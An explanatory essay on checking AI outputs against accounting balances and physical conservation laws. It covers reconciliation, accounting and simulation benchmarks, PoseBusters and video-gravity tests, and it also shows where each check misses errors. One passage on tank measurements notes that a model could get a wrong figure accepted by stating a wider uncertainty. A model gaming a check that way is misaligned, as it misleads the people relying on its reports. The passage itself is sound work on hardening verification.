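The difference between total debits and total credits can help locate the error. OpenStax's *3.6 Prepare a Trial Balance*, a textbook chapter, recommends dividing the difference by nine. If the result is a whole number, someone may have swapped two neighbouring digits, which always changes a number by a multiple of nine. The chapter also recommends halving the difference and looking for an account with that balance, since a debit listed as a credit throws the totals off by twice its amount.

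Equal debit and credit totals don't prove that a ledger is correct. CliffsNotes' *The Trial Balance* lists mistakes that leave the totals equal, including unrecorded transactions and transactions recorded in the wrong accounts.

### Bank reconciliation and the month-end close

For cash, the company can compare its own account with the bank's. The two balances rarely match on a given day because, as SPSCC's *LO 8.6 Define the Purpose of a Bank Reconciliation, and Prepare a* explains, the company learns of some transactions before the bank does, and the bank learns of others first. A reconciliation therefore adjusts both balances. In Penn State's *3.1 Bank Reconciliation*, the accountant starts with the bank's balance, adds deposits the bank hasn't processed yet and subtracts payments that haven't cleared. The accountant then takes the company's balance, adds unrecorded interest and subtracts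 unrecorded bank charges. The two results should be equal.

Two mistakes can cancel out in a balance, so accountants also match individual transactions. AccountingCoach's *Bank Reconciliation Explanation* tells readers to compare every deposit on the bank statement with the receipts in the company's cash account, and every cheque with the recorded payments.

A bank statement covers only money that has moved. Before closing a month, accountants also record unpaid bills, estimate costs not yet billed, and record the month's share of the cost of long-lived equipment (depreciation). Where they can, they check what customers owe and what suppliers are owed against outside documents. Someone reviews the result, and the accountants lock the month. An entry in a closed month has usually passed more checks than a new draft, although few companies trace every entry to its invoice.

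### Errors that leave every checked total unchanged

A little algebra shows exactly which errors can escape. For a company with $n$ accounts, an entry in signed form is a list of changes, one per account, that sums to zero:

$$e = (e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n), \qquad e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n = 0.$$

Let $d_i$ be the amount by which a model's entries make the balance of account $i$ wrong. A check adds up some of the accounts, giving account $i$ the weight $c_i$, and compares the total with what it should be. Its residual is

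$$r = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_n d_n,$$

and the check misses the error whenever $r = 0$. In a trial balance, every weight is 1. In a comparison of cash with the bank, cash has the weight 1 and every other account has 0. If a model books an $800 software bill as rent, the rent account is 800 too high and the software account 800 too low. The trial balance gives 800 − 800 = 0, and the cash comparison also gives 0, so the error escapes both.

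An error goes undetected if it leaves the total in every check unchanged. Each new check reduces the range of errors that can go undetected, unless the earlier checks already determine its total. With nine accounts, the balances can be wrong in nine independent ways. The trial balance reduces these to eight, and comparing cash with the bank's records reduces them to seven. These counts don't measure how often each error occurs, so a check that catches one common error can be more useful than several that catch rare ones.

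*Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 1996) studies a stronger internal check, which compares each account's balance with the transactions that should have produced it. In its example, a firm sells shares for $100, buys equipment for $80, earns $30 in cash and records $20 of depreciation. If someone writes the equipment balance as $92, the trial balance is off by $12 but doesn't show where the error is. The account-by-account comparison shows a $12 difference in equipment alone. If cash is $10 too low and equipment $10 too high, the errors cancel in the trial balance, but the comparison shows both. The paper proves that this method can correct any single wrong amount and detect any two, as long as no two kinds of transaction affect the same pair of accounts.

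Internal records can agree even when three amounts are wrong. For example, a bookkeeper might overstate a credit sale by $10, making the balances for sales and for money owed by customers $10 too high as well. Accounting software produces this pattern whenever someone enters a wrong amount on both sides, because it calculates the balances from the entry. The stronger check is therefore good at finding damaged or altered records, but does little to catch a model's mistake when it drafts a consistent entry with the wrong amount.

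Correct balances don't guarantee correct entries either. Suppose a model overstates one customer payment by $100 and understates another by $100. Cash and the total owed by customers are both right, but two customers will receive wrong bills. *accounting as a communication channel* (2018) describes this by splitting the list of transaction amounts into two parts. The account totals fully determine one part and reveal nothing about the other. A formula from the accounting scholar John Fellingham, quoted by Liang (2026), in *Three Entropy Measures of Double-Entry Bookkeeping Graph Classification Structure*, gives the size of the hidden part:

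$$\text{loops} = \text{entries} - \text{accounts} + 1.$$

A loop is a set of entries whose amounts can change together without changing any balance. A ledger in which 1,000 two-sided entries connect nine accounts has 992 independent loops. Comparing closing balances is therefore a weak test of the entries behind them, and matching them to the bank statement line by line is a much stronger one.

Liang also sets out three laws that hold for all double-entry records: the two sides of the balance sheet are equal, each closing balance equals the opening balance plus inflows minus outflows, and subtotals add up. A checker can apply all three to a model's financial report in seconds. They don't help decide which account a transaction belongs in, a question Liang explicitly leaves aside.

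### One month with four errors

Suppose a small design firm has a language model draft its entries for March. The firm starts the month with $20,000 in the bank and $15,000 owed by one customer. Six things happen:

- The customer pays $12,000.
- The firm bills the same customer $9,000 for new work.
- It pays $3,000 in rent.
- It pays an $800 software bill.
- It receives a repair bill for $1,200, which it hasn't yet paid.
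- A cleaning company bills it $2,500, also unpaid, but the bill goes to a former employee's email address.

The model makes four mistakes. It enters the repair bill as a debit of $1,200 and a credit of $2,100. It enters the customer's payment twice, once from the bank's notification and once from the customer's email. It books the software bill as rent. It leaves out the cleaning bill, which was not in its input. The table shows the resulting balances at the end of March, with debits positive and credits negative.

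| Account | Correct | Model's draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 28,200 | 40,200 | +12,000 |
| Owed by customers | 12,000 | 0 | −12,000 |
| Owed to suppliers | −3,700 | −2,100 | +1,600 |
| Owner's capital | −35,000 | −35,000 | 0 |
| Sales | −9,000 | −9,000 | 0 |
| Rent | 3,000 | 3,800 | +800 |
| Software | 800 | 0 | −800 |
| Repairs | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Cleaning | 2,500 | 0 | −2,500 |
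| Total | 0 | −900 | −900 |

The trial balance is off by 900, which is divisible by nine and so suggests swapped digits. The bookkeeper searches for an entry with unequal sides and finds the one for the repair bill. The check can't show whether 1,200 or 2,100 is right, so the bookkeeper has to look at the bill itself. Most accounting software would have rejected the entry when the model submitted it.

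With that entry corrected, the trial balance comes out at zero, and the bookkeeper checks the model's cash account against the bank statement. The statement shows a balance of $29,000 on 31 March. The $800 software payment hasn't cleared yet, so the adjusted balance is $28,200, $12,000 less than the cash account. The difference matches a $12,000 deposit that appears twice in the cash account but only once on the statement.

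A careless reconciliation could still miss this, because a duplicate receipt looks just like a deposit that the bank hasn't processed. If the bookkeeper, or a second model, treats it as one, the bank's side becomes 29,000 + 12,000 − 800 = $40,200, which matches the books. This explanation is easy to test, because a real deposit would appear on the April statement within days. A difference that has been explained should therefore stay open until a later record confirms the explanation.

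The software bill passes both checks even though it is booked to the wrong account. The model recorded the right amount, and when the payment clears in April, the bank statement won't show which account the firm booked it to. The bookkeeper would find the mistake by reading the invoice, or by comparing the draft with the closed books if an accountant had posted the bill correctly there.

Checking every entry against its invoice would still not reveal the cleaning bill, because the bill was never entered. The bookkeeper has to start from an outside list and check that each item on it appears in the ledger. Many suppliers send customers a monthly statement of unpaid bills, and the cleaning company's statement lists the $2,500.

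| Error | Trial balance | Bank statement | Invoices for recorded entries | Suppliers' statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal repair entry | Off by 900 | No difference | Shows the right amount | Shows the right amount |
| Receipt entered twice | No difference | Off by 12,000 | No difference | No difference |
| Software booked as rent | No difference | No difference | Shows the bill is for software | No difference |
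| Cleaning bill left out | No difference | No difference | No entry to check | Shows a missing 2,500 |

The largest error had no effect on profit. The draft shows a profit of $4,000, which doesn't change when the bookkeeper corrects the first three mistakes. Recording the missing bill reduces it to the true figure of $1,500. A firm that stopped after the trial balance and the bank reconciliation would have the correct cash balance but report a profit more than two and a half times the true figure.

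### Choosing which entries to trace

A company with hundreds of thousands of transactions has to choose which invoices to read, and auditors increasingly use software that ranks entries by how unusual they look. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in the real ledgers of four companies and measured what an auditor would find by reading only the top of each ranking. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three of the nine detectors that worked without labelled examples did best: on average, 98 of their first 100 postings were planted anomalies. At least 95.8 of those were of a single kind, postings to an account that the company had never used before. Another detector found only about a third as many anomalies, but they covered several kinds.

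Feedback from auditors helped a detector find more anomalies, but hardly more kinds of anomaly. On a separate, artificial ledger with eight kinds, letting the detector learn from each review raised the average number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, while the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

This method is poorly suited to the last two mistakes in the March example. An $800 payment booked as rent involves familiar accounts and an ordinary amount, so it is unlikely to stand out, and a detector can't rank a missing entry. A high hit rate on planted anomalies is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find the mistakes a model actually makes.

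Such tools are hard to test because real ledgers seldom mark which entries are wrong. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a real company's ledger that had no labels for errors or fraud, so it used the auditors' usual screening rules to create some. A model's score on that ledger therefore measures how well it agrees with the rules, including where the rules are wrong.

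### Testing a model on months already closed

The books for a closed month show how the company recorded each transaction, so the company can test a model against them before letting it draft live entries.

1. Choose months that the company closed after the model's training ended, and long enough ago for late bills and corrections to have appeared.
2. Collect the evidence that the bookkeeper had: bank records, invoices, contracts, the list of accounts and the entries from earlier months.
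3. Withhold the posted entries and anything that would reveal them, such as the month's financial statements or a later entry that reverses one.
4. Have the model draft the month's entries without access to the live ledger.
5. Match the draft with the posted entries by account, side, amount and date, and count missing and extra lines separately.
6. Have an accountant settle the mismatches from the documents without knowing which version the model wrote, and check a sample of the matches as well.

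The fifth step compares entries because final balances can agree even when the entries don't, as happens in the loops. Some benchmarks also compare the balances. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), for example, replays a model's entries through a ledger to produce a balance sheet.

The sixth step matters because the posted entries may not be independent of a model that has read the earlier months. If the February and March entries both record software as rent, a model that copies February will match March, and one that follows the invoice will score lower.

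### Right amounts in the wrong accounts

The most direct published test of this kind is *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, September 2026). Its 118 tasks come from the ledgers of seven real organisations that deal in crypto-assets such as Bitcoin and dollar-linked tokens. In each task, a model is given one transaction, the evidence around it and the organisation's full list of accounts, and must reproduce the entry the organisation posted. Twelve models attempted every task three times, making 4,248 attempts in total.

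On average, the 12 models got the amounts right 97.8% of the time and the side, debit or credit, 98.1% of the time. They chose the correct deciding account, the one that carries the main accounting decision in the entry, only 56.3% of the time. These averages use each model's highest-scoring attempt out of three, so they are somewhat higher than a company should expect, since it couldn't tell which attempt was best without the answers. Over all attempts, the deciding account was wrong in 47% and an amount was wrong in fewer than 5%.

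Part of the gap comes from the task. The models could see the value of each transaction, so they could often just copy the amount, but they had to choose the account from a list with a median length of 569. The right choice could depend on whether the other party belonged to the same group of companies, or on which trading strategy a payment served. A typical mistake was to pick a general account where the organisation used a specific one. Arya and colleagues show that splitting accounts makes wrong amounts easier to locate, but a longer list also contains more wrong accounts to choose from.

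This pattern is hard to check for because balancing and bank reconciliation test amounts, so a transaction in the wrong expense account passes both. Khattab and colleagues showed how little balancing proves by replacing every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The entries still balanced and passed every required check except the comparison with the answer key. On most tasks they still earned 85% of the marks, because the accounts and the debit and credit sides were right.

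The answer key records what each organisation posted, which may not be what it should have posted. Khattab and colleagues say that nobody independently audited the entries for the benchmark. If 5% of the recorded deciding accounts were wrong, an agreement rate of 56.3% would be compatible with a true accuracy between 51.3% and 61.3%. The lower figure applies if the models repeated all of those mistakes, and the higher one if they gave the correct account in every such case. The models could well have repeated mistakes, because the evidence for every task included the history of similar transactions.

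The choice of tasks also limits how far the result applies. Khattab and colleagues kept only transactions for which the visible evidence was enough to work out the posted entry. In practice, a model would also encounter transactions with missing invoices or unknown counterparties, and it would need to detect when the evidence was insufficient.

### When two zero balances agree

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unaudited entries by using invented companies. The benchmark, which the data company Mercor built with the finance-software firm Ramp and published in July 2026, contains 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, each at the end of a month. Accounting experts planted contradictions in the files, solved the tasks and wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each. To check the answers, independent experts solved 20 tasks from scratch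 and disagreed with the original answers on 3 of 276 criteria.

The best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. On 93 tasks (58%), no model met every criterion in any of its eight attempts. These numbers don't estimate how models would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the companies on which earlier models did worst. In 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, most failures came from reasoning. Often, a model found the right documents and then applied the wrong rule. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A balance check would not catch this mistake, because the entry's debits and credits are still equal.

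A reconciliation can mislead when both records omit the same item. In one worked example, a fictional law firm pays some costs on behalf of its clients and expects to recover them later. Those payments belong in an asset account because the clients owe the firm the money. The firm also keeps a separate list of these advances, and the task was to reconcile the list with the account and check whether every cost was in the right place. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found that both showed $0.00 and concluded that the account needed no adjustment. But the firm had booked $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense, and the two balances matched only because the fees were missing from both records.

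Accountants often meet this kind of shared error. The list and the account come from the same bookkeeping decisions, so a cost classified as an expense at the start never reaches either. To find it, the model needed the lawyers' invoices and a document that set out which costs the firm could recover. It had retrieved the invoices but never opened the document.

### A simulated town whose books always balanced

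Exact reconciliation can also make a study look better validated than it is. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, where they worked, shopped and ran businesses for up to 26 simulated weeks. The software logged every payment. In all 91 accepted runs, the change in each agent's wealth equalled the sum of its recorded transactions, and the agents' combined money matched the system's own total at all 41,328 recorded points in time.

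A second program recalculated the results from exported data and ran 19 checks, 17 of which passed in every run. The other two concerned an outdated summary of inequality and a count of the text the models had processed, so neither affected the ledgers.

Balanced ledgers are good evidence that the software didn't lose, duplicate or invent money, and they support findings about where money went inside the simulation. When 20 agents in each of nine runs received a gift of 5,000 rupees, the ledgers could show that the agents still held 96.7% of it about 13 simulated days later. If the simulation hadn't conserved money, a bug could have produced the same result.

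The reconciliation doesn't show that the agents behave like people. Each purchase moves the same sum from buyer to seller, so the books would balance whether the agents spent 3% of the gift or 50%. They spent 3–4%, whereas Regmi and colleagues cite estimates of 20–50% for human households. Some of this gap may come from timing, since studies of households usually follow spending for months.

When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model behind the agents, Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and kept the town the same, median wealth fell by 23% and agents moved between wealth groups much more often. Both versions reconciled exactly, but they can't both be accurate pictures of the same town, and reconciliation is no basis for preferring either. Testing realism would require outside data, such as records of what shops in Pokhara sold after a holiday or what households there did with a cash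 transfer.

The two layers of checking also both rely on the simulation's data. The second program reads data that the simulation exported, so it can catch a truncated file or a calculation error. But if the simulation charged the wrong price for a meal and moved that amount of money, neither program would detect the error.

### Restatements and differences of policy

When a company finds a serious mistake in a year it has already closed, international accounting rules (IAS 8) generally require it to correct that year's figures in the next accounts it publishes. The company may leave the old ledger locked and show the corrected figures only in the new report, next to the current year's. The same period then has two official figures. If a company reported sales of $50 million for 2024 and restated them to $48 million a year later, an AI output of $48 million would match the second report but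 not the first.

A checker therefore has to record the version, period and unit a claim refers to. For a summary of what investors knew in early 2025, the right figure is 50. For an analysis of how the business has grown, it is probably 48. In a test on closed months, the tester has to decide in advance whether to grade against the original or the corrected entries. Restated periods are unusually useful for testing because they reveal some of the errors in the original books. If a model working from the original documents reproduces the company's mistake, that is direct evidence of a shared error. However, the model must not have seen the restatement, and corrected mistakes aren't a fair sample of all mistakes. Falsified accounts can also balance.

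Some mismatches involve no mistake. Suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at $10 each, then another 100 at $12, and sells 100. If it assumes that the oldest lamps sold first, its cost of sales is $1,000 and its remaining stock is worth $1,200. If it uses the average price, both figures are $1,100. Accounting rules allow either method. Switching from the first to the second adds $100 to cost of sales and takes $100 from stock. These changes sum to zero, as they do when someone books software as rent, so checking the sum can't separate an error from a permitted choice.

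Crypto-assets are an extreme example of varied accounting treatment. Khattab and colleagues cite research showing that US listed companies holding them between 2013 and 2022, before there was a dedicated standard, accounted for them in widely different ways. Two accountants who agree on the treatment may still arrange the entry differently. In the benchmark, 1,917 attempts met every accounting criterion, but 92 of them failed a required check, for example because the model had merged two recorded postings into one with the same net amount.

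A company that tests a model on its own books can reduce such mismatches by giving the model its written accounting policies, including which purchases it treats as equipment and how it values stock. The reviewer then needs a separate category for entries that follow accounting rules but not the company's policy. The company would still want to correct these, because switching methods from month to month can make profit appear to rise or fall when the business hasn't changed.

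## Physical limits and conservation laws

A physical law can show that an output is wrong even when nobody has recorded the right answer. If a model's output shows a closed tank gaining more water than flowed into it, the output is wrong. Unlike a trial balance, a physical balance relies on measurements, so it almost never comes out at exactly zero. The checker has to decide how large a residual to allow.

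### Bounds, rate limits and balances

Suppose a tank can hold 500 units of water and contains 300 at noon. According to a model's output, storage rose by 52 units over the next hour.

An absolute bound limits a quantity at any one moment. The tank can't contain less than 0 units or more than 500. A rate limit restricts how much the quantity can change in a given time. If the inlet pipe carries at most 120 units an hour and the outlet at most 80, the contents can't rise by more than 120 units or fall by more than 80 in an hour. A balance uses the actual flows, since inflow minus outflow must equal the change in storage. If the meters show 100 units in and 60 out, the contents must have risen by 40.

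| Check | What the checker needs | Changes in storage that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bound | The tank's size and its contents at noon | −300 to +200 |
| Rate limit | The capacity of the two pipes | −80 to +120 |
| Balance | Meter readings for the hour | +34 to +46 |

Only the balance rules out the claim of 52. It is much tighter than the other two checks, but it depends on two meters, while the bound and the rate limit mostly depend on fixed facts about the equipment. It also requires a complete list of every flow into and out of the tank. If the tank leaks or rain falls into it, the equation lacks a term, and a correct claim can fail the check.

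### How measurement error sets the tolerance

The range of 34 to 46 in the table comes from the accuracy of the readings. Suppose each meter has a standard error of 2 units, which is the typical size of its random error, and the model gives its own figure as 52 ± 1. The residual is

$$r = 100 - 60 - 52 = -12.$$

If the three errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of the residual is

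$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} = 3.$$

The residual is four standard errors from zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce one that large about once in 16,000 tries, so the claim fails.

A common tolerance is two standard errors, or 6 units here. A check with this tolerance rejects a correct claim about 5% of the time and accepts many wrong ones. If the true rise is 40, a claim of 44 leaves a residual of −4 on average, and with meters this noisy the check would catch the error only about one time in four.

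Adding up the residuals over a longer period can expose small errors. If the model overstates the change in storage by 4 units every hour, the total residual after 30 hours will be around −120, while its standard error will be only 3 × √30, or about 16. This works if the meters' errors vary from hour to hour. An inflow meter that always reads 4 units low would produce the same −120 even if the model were perfectly accurate.

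The checker should also be wary of the ±1, because it comes from the model. Had the model written 52 ± 6, the standard error would have been √(4 + 4 + 36), or about 6.6, and the same wrong figure would have passed. Calculating the tolerance from the meters alone prevents a model from getting a wrong figure accepted by stating a wider uncertainty. It gives a standard error of 2.8 and still rejects 52.

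Errors in the two flows can cancel. If both meters read 5 units too high, they show 105 in and 65 out, and the difference is still 40. A model that reports both flows 5 units too high also passes the check, just as a bill booked to the wrong account passes a trial balance. Matching errors are especially likely when a technician calibrated both meters against the same faulty standard.

### Three readings of the same sunlight

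The Baseline Surface Radiation Network, a group of stations that measure sunlight and heat radiation for climate research, uses a balance of this kind to find faulty readings. One instrument measures all the sunlight that falls on a level surface, $G$. A second follows the Sun and measures only the direct beam, $B$. A third stands in the shade of a small ball or disc and measures the diffuse light from the rest of the sky, $D$. If the Sun is at an angle $\theta$ from directly overhead, the readings should satisfy

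$$G = D + B\cos\theta.$$

Charles Long and Ellsworth Dutton's tests for the network require the two sides to agree within 8% when the Sun is less than 75° from overhead, and within 15% when it is lower. These limits apply only when the right-hand side exceeds 50 watts per square metre, because small errors make the ratio meaningless in weak light.

The same test works on values that a model has supplied. Suppose a model fills a gap in the record of total sunlight at a moment when the Sun was 60° from overhead, the direct beam was 800 watts per square metre and the diffuse light was 100. The total should be 100 + 800 × 0.5 = 500, so the test accepts anything from 460 to 540. A filled-in value of 450 fails. But if dust had dimmed the direct and diffuse readings by 10%, they would be 720 and 90, and the expected total would be 90 + 720 × 0.5 = 450. A model that had learned from equally dusty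 readings of total sunlight could then supply the wrong value of 450 and pass.

The network also sets bounds on single readings. The direct beam can't be stronger at the ground than above the atmosphere, where it averages about 1,361 watts per square metre. For total sunlight, the upper limit is

$$G_{\max} = 1.5\,S\,(\cos\theta)^{1.2} + 100,$$

where $S$ is the strength of the beam above the atmosphere. With the Sun 60° from overhead, this gives 989, although only about 680 watts per square metre reach a level surface above the atmosphere. The limit has to be higher because the bright edges of broken clouds can briefly reflect extra light onto the sensor. The lower limit is −4 rather than 0. Sunlight can't be negative, but at night the instrument loses heat to the cold sky and may read slightly below zero. A bound that ignored these effects would reject good data.

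### What PoseBusters tests

Drug researchers use AI models to predict how a ligand, usually a small molecule such as a drug, fits into a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3 predict the positions of the atoms in both at once. Checking a prediction's accuracy requires an experimental structure, which researchers seldom have for a new drug candidate. Without one, they can still find some errors by checking the predicted structure against the known sizes of atoms and lengths of chemical bonds. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, point out that software can run these checks while the model is still generating the structure.

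PoseBusters, which Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane published in 2024, is a widely used set of such tests. Distances on this scale are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The main tests cover:

- **Bond lengths and angles.** Each may fall at most 25% outside the range expected for the atoms involved.
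- **Flatness.** Atoms in aromatic rings, and around double bonds between carbon atoms, must lie within 0.25 Å of a shared plane.
- **Overlap within the ligand.** Atoms that share no bond must not sit too close together.
- **Overlap with the protein.** Ligand and protein atoms must keep a minimum distance, and at most 7.5% of the ligand's volume may lie inside the protein.

Other tests check the ligand's internal energy and whether the prediction has replaced part of the ligand with its mirror image. A 25% margin on a 1.5 Å bond is almost 0.4 Å, far more than real bonds of one type normally vary, so a bond length outside the margin is usually good evidence of a defect.

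Two of the tests concern nearby water molecules and four concern cofactors, the helper molecules that some proteins need. *AtomSteer* (2026) explains that a prediction with no water and no cofactors passes all six automatically, so a researcher who counts these passes would overstate how much the check covers.

### Valid molecules in the wrong place

Co-folding models often produce impossible structures because they place atoms freely in space and learn the rules of chemistry mostly from examples. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues had Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3 make five predictions for each target and counted the target as valid if at least one prediction had no violations. Two of their test sets come from the PoseBusters project and two from CASP, a long-running structure-prediction contest.

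| Test set | Targets | Boltz-2 | OpenFold-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters, single protein chains | 134 | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| PoseBusters, complexes | 164 | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| CASP15 | 66 | 69.7% | 81.8% |
| CASP16 | 52 | 53.8% | 69.2% |

These rates are based on the validity criteria used by Boltz's developers, not on the PoseBusters tests, despite the names of the test sets. The criteria include a check for overlap between protein chains, which probably explains why the complexes did so much worse than the single chains. Rates for a single prediction would be even lower.

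Pass rates can depend more on the choice of criteria than on the choice of model. *Blitz* (Mathew, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Boltz-2 that steers atoms away from violations during generation. Its outputs passed Boltz's own checks 98.5% of the time but passed PoseBusters only 60.9% of the time. Steering corrects the defects its rules cover, so a high score on similar rules is little evidence that the outputs are free of other defects.

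Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues then corrected the structures during the last 40 of the 200 generation steps. Their software pushed overlapping atoms apart and repaired distorted ligands, moving atoms by small, capped amounts. After these corrections, every target in every test set had a valid prediction. For Boltz-2 on the PoseBusters complexes, validity rose from 50% to 100%, but the share of ligands within 2 Å of their true position stayed at 62.1%. In one case, all five predictions from the steered version of Boltz-2 were physically valid but put the ligand in the same wrong position.

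### A good accuracy score for a broken structure

Comparison with an experimental structure can also miss physical violations. Researchers often score predictions with lDDT, a 0-to-1 measure of how well the distances between nearby atoms match those in the experimental structure. It allows some error in each distance, so a predicted structure can score well even if many of its bonds are slightly too long or some of its atoms overlap.

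Mathew and colleagues showed how large this blind spot can be on a benchmark of about 2,300 targets. They compared Protenix, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3 that normally refines its prediction in 200 steps, with a version cut to one step. The scoring software has an optional stereochemical check, which penalises distances that involve badly formed or overlapping parts of the molecule.

| Sampler | lDDT without the check | lDDT with the check | Violations per target |
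|---|---|---|---|
| Protenix, 200 steps | 0.859 | 0.856 | 4 |
| Protenix, one step | 0.859 | 0.543 | 1,564 |
| AlphaFold 3 with Blitz, 8 steps | 0.865 | 0.864 | 5 |

Without the check, the one-step version looked as good as the full one. With the check on, its score fell by about 32 points on a 100-point scale. Blitz, the researchers' own method for speeding up these models, lost almost nothing, so the result doesn't show that faster models must break molecules. It does show that a developer who reported only the unchecked score could make a model 200 times shorter and miss what had gone wrong.

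### Accurate structures that fail the tests

A physical test can also reject a good prediction. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) shows ligands that were in the right place and correctly bound to a metal ion, but that PoseBusters flagged as too close and overlapping. Atoms that bind to a metal sit closer to it than unbonded atoms would, so a rule for ordinary contacts can flag a real bond as a collision. The paper gives examples but doesn't count them, so the rate of such false alarms is unknown.

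A larger comparison, *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic et al., 2026), gives a rough idea of how often accurate predictions are physically invalid. It examined 13,396 sets of 25 predictions from seven models. In some sets, all 25 predictions put the ligand within 2 Å of its experimental position and reproduced its contacts with the protein. On average across the models, 5.5% of these accurate sets contained no prediction that passed the PoseBusters validity checks.

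These failures may be real errors. Two ångströms is longer than most bonds, so a ligand can be in the right place by this standard and still have a bent ring. Some failures also reflect one recurring defect. Scarpellini and colleagues found that 7.8% of complexes predicted by Boltz-1x, an older steered model, failed the flatness test for double bonds. In 3.2%, the ligand overlapped too much with the protein, and none failed on bond lengths or angles. A researcher may want to repair a bent group that should be flat rather than discard the whole prediction.

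Physical tests can't show which of the predictions that pass them are accurate. Broster and colleagues found that agreement among a model's 25 predictions was a better guide to accuracy than the model's confidence score. Their agreement score ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 86.6% of the time, compared with 75.7% for confidence. However, high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can predict the same wrong position every time.

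### The gravity requested and the gravity shown

Physical laws determine the form of a motion but often not its numerical values. Without air resistance, a thrown ball follows a parabola on any planet, and the parabola's shape depends on the local gravity. If a user asks for a video of a ball falling on the Moon and the ball falls smoothly at Jupiter's gravity, the video breaks no physical law but doesn't show what the user asked for. In this case, the request itself can serve as the anchor.

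Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, used this idea in September 2026 to test three open video models. Their software finds the ball in each frame, fits the equation

$$y(t) = y_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

to its height, and compares the resulting gravity $g$ with the requested value. If a model follows requests, a plot of measured against requested values has a slope of 1. If it ignores them, the slope is 0. On videos from an ordinary physics simulator, across gravity and five other quantities, the software recovered a slope of 1.0001, so the measuring method itself worked.

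The video models did much worse. Given written prompts for gravity between 5 and 15 metres per second squared, CogVideoX produced about 11.4 with one random seed (the number that sets the noise from which a video starts) and about 7.1 with another, whatever value was requested. The average of those two is 9.3, close to Earth's 9.8, so a benchmark that averaged over seeds could make the model look nearly right when neither video was. CogVideoX and a second model, DynamiCrafter, also showed balls bouncing with almost no loss of energy when prompted for a weaker bounce.

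Khanbayov and Kurban also had a vision-language model rate how physically realistic 630 videos looked. Its ratings had almost no correlation with how well the motion fitted a physical law. It gave 5 out of 5 to a video that dissolved into visual noise and 1 to a clean fall. The test used one small model and one prompt, so better judges may exist. But even a perfect judge of appearance would have to measure a smooth fall to tell whether it had the requested gravity.

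The evidence is narrow. Only five of the 18 combinations of model and physical quantity produced enough measurable motion to estimate a slope, and two of those estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slope of 1. The third model, LTX-Video, mostly failed to make the ball fall. All three models are older, and the test scenes were plain shapes unlike their training footage, so the results don't show how well current video models follow such requests.

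### Hidden conservation checks

A simulation that outputs numbers as well as pictures allows stricter tests. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 168 tasks. Each task was to write a program that simulates something such as smoke, falling cloth or colliding balls. The agents knew which quantities their programs had to record, including positions, speeds and forces, but not which laws the graders would test. Each program that ran successfully got a visual score and a physics score, and its final score was their average. The best agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged 48.7 and 46.7 out of 100.

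GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation of billiard balls scored 99.5 for appearance. The balls didn't pass through one another, and the forces between them cancelled, as they should. But the simulation failed the momentum balance, which requires that

$$\text{change in total momentum} = \text{total outside force} \times \text{time}.$$

Either the balls moved wrongly or the program's record omitted an outside force, such as friction with the table. The residual doesn't show which, so an engineer would have to look at the code. Across all rigid-body tasks, the same agent averaged 65.5 for appearance and 44.2 for physics.

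Passing the conservation checks was equally weak evidence that a simulation had produced the required behavior. In one task, moving air should have spun a wind turbine. In GPT-5.6 Sol's version, the turbine barely moved, but the physics score was perfect because both sides of every equation were close to zero. A similar coincidence misled the model that compared two zero balances at the fictional law firm. In another task, an arch of loose blocks should have stayed up. One agent's arch stood and another's collapsed, but their physics scores were nearly identical because falling blocks conserve mass and momentum just as standing ones do.

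Jiang and colleagues covered this gap with the visual score, which measures whether the expected event happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models being tested, judged this from 20 frames of each video. Its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human experts, who agreed with each other slightly less. For an event as simple as a turbine turning, a numerical test could replace the judge, for example by requiring a minimum rotation speed.

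### Measurements that fit too well

A residual can also be suspiciously small. In the tank example, random error should leave a residual of about 3 units in a typical hour, so a month of exact zeros would suggest that someone had calculated one of the three numbers from the other two. A standard statistic tests for this. Divide each residual $r_i$ by its standard error $\sigma_i$, square the result and add up:

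$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

If the errors are independent and have the stated size, $Q$ should be close to $n$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. For 30 hours, $Q$ should be about 30, with a standard deviation of about 8. A value of 90 suggests that the claims are wrong or the meters are less accurate than their manufacturers state, while a value near zero suggests that nobody measured the numbers separately.

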